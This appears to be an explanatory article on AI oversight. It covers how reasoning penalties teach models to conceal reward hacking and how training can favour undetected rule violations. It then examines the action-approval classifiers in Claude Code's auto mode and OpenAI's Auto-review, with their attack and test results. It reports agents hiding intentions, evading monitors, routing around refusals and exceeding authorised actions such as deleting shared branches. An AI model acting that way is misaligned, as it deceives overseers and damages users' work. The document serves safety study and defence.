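A model can learn to hide shortcuts without planning to deceive anyone. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for passing the tests, and the grader subtracts 0.5 if the reasoning mentions a shortcut. An honest attempt that fails gets 0. An attempt that takes a shortcut and mentions it gets 0.5, and one that takes the same shortcut without mentioning it gets 1. Training makes the unmentioned shortcut more common because it scores highest. Raising the penalty to 2 would make mentioning the shortcut score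 worse than failing honestly, but taking it without mentioning it would still score highest.

Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Cheng adds that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has more control over its chain of thought than any current model, as measured by CoTControl, a benchmark that did not exist when Google released the model. Gemini models in general also have more control than OpenAI's, but the figures do not show whether training on the reasoning is the cause.

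### OpenAI's deliberate experiment, and penalties on answers alone

OpenAI had deliberately produced the same effect in an experiment published in March 2025. Its researchers made a critic that read an agent's reasoning part of the reward. A little training against this critic made the agents more capable and better behaved, but after a lot of it they learned to hide their intentions while still hacking their rewards at a significant rate. OpenAI advised developers not to put strong optimisation pressure on the reasoning of frontier models. If the reasoning is unfit for users to read, a separate model can summarise it for them, which leaves the original intact for monitoring.

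The early benefit in OpenAI's experiment makes the penalty more dangerous in practice. A developer who tries it briefly sees an improvement and has no obvious reason to stop, because the training gradually makes the measure that would normally reveal a problem less reliable.

Leaving the reasoning out of the reward may not be enough either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* finds that penalties on a model's answers alone can make its reasoning misleading. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may generalise and write safe-looking reasoning too. Also, because each token depends on the ones before it, safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both. The paper proposes a remedy for each problem. In Google's comparison run, the words stayed roughly constant without direct pressure, so this indirect effect is evidently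 not always large.

Ordinary training may also weaken this kind of monitoring. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied two rough indicators: how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning contains. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase their control over what their reasoning contains. The researchers expect the reasoning of more capable models to become harder to monitor.

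### When a penalty teaches evasion

Developers can penalise what the agent does instead of what it writes, but a similar problem arises if the critic misses some violations. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that gets a reward for completing a mission and a penalty whenever a monitor detects that it has broken a safety rule. With a reward of 1 for success, breaking the rule pays if

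p₁ − q × P > p₀

where p₁ is the chance of success if the agent breaks the rule, p₀ the chance if it obeys, q the chance of detection and P the penalty.

Suppose an agent earns 1 for succeeding and loses 5 if it is caught breaking a rule. It succeeds 90% of the time if it breaks the rule and 30% if it obeys. At a detection rate of 20%, breaking the rule earns −0.1 on average and obeying it earns 0.3. If the agent happens to find methods that halve the detection rate, breaking the rule earns 0.4, more than obeying it does, so further training makes the agent less safe.

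A larger penalty deters violations at lower detection rates, but it also makes false alarms more harmful. With a penalty of 20, breaking the rule earns more reward than obeying it only if the monitor detects fewer than 3% of violations. If the monitor also wrongly flags 1% of honest attempts, the average reward for obeying falls from 0.3 to 0.1, and the agent may learn to avoid harmless actions that resemble violations.

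Baum argues that such training favours treating safety rules as obstacles to get around, rather than as evidence of what the developers want. By a similar argument, it also favours reasoning that justifies breaking the rules, even if the reward never grades that reasoning. Separate training in good behaviour may not help, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart can learn to respect the rules only during the training in good behaviour. Baum connects this with the Hugging Face incident, in which a model carried out an unauthorised cyberattack even though it appeared to understand its safety instructions.

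The analysis shows which behaviour the reward favours, but not how often training produces it. An agent that never tries a violation gets no reward for one, and the KL penalty makes behaviour that was rare in the original model less likely to become common. But a better monitor raises the detection rate only until the agent finds violations it still misses. If developers leave the monitor out of the reward, training no longer directly pushes the agent to evade it, and they can still use it to measure what the agent does or to block an action before it runs.

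## The classifier that approves actions in Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it asks the developer's permission before most actions that could change something. In auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026, a classifier decides whether those actions run. Unlike the rewards used in training, the classifier does not change the agent's weights.

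Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' mistakes. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to restructure a live database. Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager because the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user intended.

### Approval fatigue

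Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97% by August. The company attributes the high acceptance rate partly to approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly every command if nearly all of them were harmless. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of requests to run a single action. This comparison is not conclusive either, because people often reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger.

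Many users avoid the prompts by approving broad categories of commands in advance or by switching the prompts off. In June 2026, 5% of active users of the command-line version had a rule that let Claude run any shell command without asking. Another 43% had a rule that let it run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost as much. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. OpenAI has the same problem with its coding agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had approved all commands beginning with the word "python".

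The prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had allowed all actions in advance. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A short command can start a long script that the user has never read.

Asking more often can therefore make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that asks a person about five actions a day with one that asks about 500. By the 300th harmless request, the person is approving by habit and lets a dangerous one through. The paper treats attention as limited, so a guard should use it only on the few decisions that need it. Experienced users may already reserve their attention in a similar way. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which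 they turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often.

### Which actions the classifier checks

Most actions don't go through the classifier. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files freely because this doesn't change anything. It also allows edits to files inside the project because developers can review them later in version control, which records changes to the code. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

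Claude Code applies the user's own rules before the classifier. A rule that forbids an action always blocks it, and a narrow rule that permits one, such as running a particular test command, lets it through. But Claude Code suspends broad rules that permit actions while auto mode is on, because they would let the commands that can do the most damage bypass the classifier.

The classifier is a judge built from a general language model with a long prompt, and it can only allow or block actions. In March the model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the default is now Claude Sonnet 5, according to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*. The March prompt had more than 20 rules against actions such as destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting code or services from outside the project, bypassing review, and disrupting other people's work. It made a few exceptions, such as installing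 software packages that the project already lists.

Like gpt-oss-safeguard, the classifier reads its rules each time it checks an action, so a company can change them without retraining it. Anthropic advises companies to describe their trusted repositories, storage and internal websites in ordinary prose, as they would to a new engineer. Until they do, the classifier treats only the project folder and the repositories already linked to it as trusted, and may block a routine upload to the company's own servers.

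### A quick decision and a reasoned one

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, a model instructed to err on the side of blocking answers with a single token, yes or no. If the answer is to allow, the action runs. Otherwise, the model reads the same material again and reasons about it before making the final decision. Because the same model runs both stages and only the last instruction differs, the second stage can reuse most of the computation from the first. The cascades that filter Claude's replies for weapons content instead use a small classifier to screen traffic for a larger one.

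Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 machine-written attempts to send private data outside the company.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only overturn blocks, so it reduces false positives but lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage caught. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Among 10,000 actions, the second stage prevents about 810 false blocks and lets through roughly one more dangerous action. If a tool wrongly blocked one command in twelve, many users would probably go back to switching off all checks.

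The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it is based on only 52 dangerous actions, of which the classifier missed nine. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic's set is small because it includes only actions that Claude attempted in real sessions and that an employee refused or a later review flagged. It leaves out dangerous actions that neither employees nor reviewers recognised, and the classifier may miss those more often.

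False positives are rare for a single action but add up over a session. If the classifier checks 200 harmless actions in a session, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or 55%. With the first stage alone, the same session would have about 17 false blocks.

### Keeping persuasion and planted instructions out

The classifier reads what the user wrote and the actions that Claude took or proposes to take. Claude Code removes Claude's messages so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision. For example, an agent trying to delete a folder might write that the user had implicitly agreed to it, or that the folder definitely belongs to the agent. Without those claims, the classifier has to compare the command with the user's request.

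Claude Code also removes the results of actions, such as the contents of a file or web page, from the classifier's input. This protects the classifier from prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read, hoping that the agent will follow them instead of the user's. The classifier can't follow instructions that it never receives. It can still block an action that they lead to, such as sending passwords to an unknown website, because the action conflicts with the user's request whatever prompted it.

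Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs. Adding Claude's messages and the results of its actions made the classifier worse at catching overeager behaviour, perhaps because a longer record gave the agent's own view of events more influence. Showing the classifier only the actions gave the lowest miss rate, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The disadvantage is that the classifier lacks facts the agent has looked up. If a user asks Claude to cancel a job on a shared computer and Claude finds the job's number in a list, the classifier cannot check whether the number is right or whose job it is. Anthropic accepted this limitation in return for protection from injection. It has since restored some context through channels it controls. For instance, before a command that would discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and gives the classifier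 the result.

The agent has to read files and web pages, so a separate screen scans this material before it reaches the agent and adds a warning if anything looks like an attempt to take control. The agent is then supposed to treat the text with suspicion and return to the user's request. To succeed, an attack has to get past this screen, redirect the agent, and produce an action that the classifier judges both safe and consistent with the user's wishes.

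Agents can also hand parts of a task to other agents, called subagents. A subagent receives its instructions from the main agent, so even a task the user never authorised looks authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task before the main agent hands it over, while it can still compare the task with the user's own words. It also reviews the subagent's work at the end, in case something the subagent read has misled it.

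### When a vague request counts as consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. One user asked Claude to clean up a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. Claude decided to force-push, which replaces the code's existing history and can erase other people's work. The classifier identified the force-push but treated the cleanup request as consent. In other cases, it extended the user's approval of an earlier, similar action to a new one.

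These consent errors are difficult to remove because the classifier must also allow actions the user did authorize. A user who asks for a force-push should get one. People rarely spell out each step of a task, and requiring explicit permission for every step would be little better than manual mode. Anthropic tried to correct the errors by rewording the classifier's prompt, but found no version that helped more than it hurt.

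According to Anthropic's documentation, the current rules require an approval to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch whose history Claude will overwrite. Telling Claude "you can force-push" is not enough. An approval normally covers one action, so the next force-push needs another approval. Some rules hold whatever the user says, including the rule against sending private data outside the company. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

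The classifier enforces prohibitions that a user states in the conversation. If a user tells Claude not to push any code until she has reviewed it, the classifier blocks pushes it would otherwise allow, even if Claude decides that the review is over. The classifier rereads the conversation each time to find the ban, so the ban can be lost when Claude Code shortens the earlier part of a long session. A permanent rule in the settings can't be lost this way.

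### After a block

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without trying to get around the block. After a false positive, Claude therefore usually has to make one extra attempt, and the session continues. The user can look through the blocked actions and approve one for a retry.

Auto mode pauses and permission prompts return after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. If its errors were independent, a classifier with a 0.4% false positive rate would block three particular harmless actions in a row only about once in 16 million times. Three blocks in a row therefore suggest either that the agent keeps trying to do something it should not, or that the classifier lacks some fact about the company's systems and makes the same mistake each time. Anthropic says the second is the usual cause.

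How well this works depends on whether the agent abides by the refusal. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one software practitioner described personally refusing several of an agent's requests, but the agent carried on by another route. The practitioner could not tell whether it was still keeping to the limit. The classifier at least checks each new attempt, if it is a kind of action the classifier reviews.

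### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar system for Codex, called Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit files in certain folders and run local commands but can't access the internet. When Codex tries to do something outside those limits, a second agent decides whether to allow it. Auto mode instead checks actions based on their type, with or without a sandbox.

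In an illustration from OpenAI's internal use, Codex took 10,000 actions, and 9,280 of them stayed in the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

Auto-review receives more information than Anthropic's classifier does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it sees Codex's visible messages and the results of its actions, but not its private reasoning, and it can look up missing facts. It could therefore check who owns a job before Codex cancels it. But this access means that text planted in a file can reach the reviewer as well as the agent.

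In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review refused 90.3% of machine-written overeager actions. It also refused 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection when the attacker was trying to run code, steal secrets or upload data. That rate fell to 90.2% when the test also included deleting and altering data, though Trębacz and colleagues say many of the additional misses were not serious. They also report that red-teamers found ways to mislead Auto-review, and they warn against relying on it to stop a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions.

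### People and the classifier on the same commands

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans, and published evidence that it was safer than human approval. In the main experiment, a research company paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not that the study was about this prompt. Approving the prompt did no harm, because only the displayed text was different.

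Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is much better evidence of approval fatigue than the 97% approval rate, because testers should have refused every planted command.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. These figures imply that requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, hardly more than the classifier alone. Adding a tired reviewer after the classifier would have caught only six of the 116 commands it missed.

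The size of the gap may be different in ordinary work. The testers were using an environment that the researchers had set up, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted everything in it. A developer connected to her company's live database has more reason to read the prompt. But people who know that someone is evaluating them may take more care than usual. The study also used clearly dangerous commands, whereas the hard cases for the classifier are those in which the danger depends on what the user meant.

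The August article also does not give a new false positive rate, and the 89% figure would be less impressive if the classifier had also blocked many harmless commands. Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's article, accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it still allowed 11% of the dangerous commands.

### Sessions from real use

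Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A language model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

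These are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions, so they are hard to interpret without the flagging rates, which Anthropic did not publish. Suppose the safety systems flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because an attempt that the classifier blocked could also raise a flag. Out of 100,000 sessions of each kind, 6.3 manual sessions and 7.2 auto mode sessions would then contain serious harm, so auto mode would be slightly worse. People also choose a mode to suit the task, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different work.

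Customers' accounts show more about how people work with auto mode than about how safe it is. Vorwerck (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block, which Vorwerck takes as a sign that the classifier is useful. But false positives alone could produce that figure. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 such actions has about a 10% chance of a false block. One Gusto engineer agreed with the blocks he had seen, but he still turns off auto mode and checks each action himself when working on live infrastructure. Anthropic recommends the same for high-stakes changes.

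### Tests with deliberate attacks

Anthropic commissioned two outside groups to attack the system. Over two weeks, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It showed Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it protects. Apollo then tested it again, partly with attacks that Anthropic had not seen.

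On those unseen attacks, the improved classifier caught about half of the ones the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of the ones the earlier version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on unseen attacks is more convincing, because a developer can always patch the examples it has been shown. Apollo built the attacks to defeat the classifier, so the miss rates do not predict how often it fails in normal use.

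Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection by running 72 scenarios ten times each, with attacks that aimed to steal data, commit fraud or trick the user into revealing a password. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

These figures are weaker evidence about auto mode than they appear, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it, which left the classifier little to stop. With all permission checks off, the average success rate was 0.09%, or about two of 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models. Auto-review's effect is easier to see, because 19.03% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded when it had full access, and Auto-review cut successful attacks by about 70%.

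Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, which should have favoured OpenAI if it favoured anyone, so the Claude models' advantage is probably real. But Trajectory Labs did not design the attacks to beat the newer models or the classifier, and a determined attacker would adapt to both. The test also left out the protections in each company's browser tools, and OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

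Willison, who had predicted a coding agent security disaster for 2026, wanted more independent confirmation before he believed that Anthropic had solved prompt injection. He was not sure that any version of auto mode could stop one attack he had thought of, and he preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

### Independent tests

Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates on harder material. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests to delete old branches or files, cancel jobs or restart services. They made many requests deliberately vague and placed things the user had authorised Claude to change beside similar things it should leave alone. For example, a user might ask Claude to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system with several similar jobs, some belonging to the user's colleagues.

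Claude attempted 253 actions that changed something, of which 142 went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode allowed 81.0% of those 142 (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%), partly because the classifier does not check edits to project files, which made up 93 of the 253 actions.

Even among the 160 actions that it reviewed, the classifier failed to block 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. It blocked both kinds at about the same rate, so on this test it was no better than chance at telling them apart. Some of the false positives are repeats, because Claude retried blocked commands one at a time and each retry counted again.

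The result fits the classifier's design. The classifier does not receive the results of Claude's searches, which are often the only record of whether a job belongs to the user. It seems to have relied instead on how risky a command looked. When the requests involved important systems rather than minor ones, the false positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, while the miss rate fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%.

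Ji and colleagues stress that their figure does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose requests near the limits of what the user had authorised, and most real requests are clearer. They tested the April 2026 version with one model and simulated systems. A language model decided which actions were authorised, and a person who checked 50 of its decisions agreed with 44.

A later paper, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested auto mode on harm that the text of a command does not reveal. For example, the same command to clear out temporary files can be harmless in one project and delete the source code in another, depending on a script in the project. In 682 tasks with various risks, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 19.7% when the agent needed no approval. In 102 tasks where a tool that the user had asked for hid the damage, 62.7% ended in harm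 with auto mode and 71.6% without approval. The comparison is only approximate because the team ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model instead of Claude, and ran the agent without approval in different software.

Other systems that judge the text of a command did no better on the tasks with hidden damage. When gpt-oss-safeguard-20b decided which commands could run, 62.7% of those tasks also ended in harm. The team's system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and records what it does to files, passwords and the network. A language model reads this record and decides whether to keep the changes or undo them. When Caper replaced auto mode's classifier inside Claude Code, with the same model making the decisions, the share of tasks ending in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the tasks with hidden damage and from 14.8% to 10.0% on the larger set.

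When the model predicted a command's effects, it prevented about as much harm as when it was given the observed effects, but it blocked 61.8% of harmless commands in a matching set of tasks, compared with 1.0%. Undoing a command cannot recall data that has already left the computer, so Wu and colleagues kept the isolated copy off the internet. They did not test Caper against an attacker who knew how it worked.
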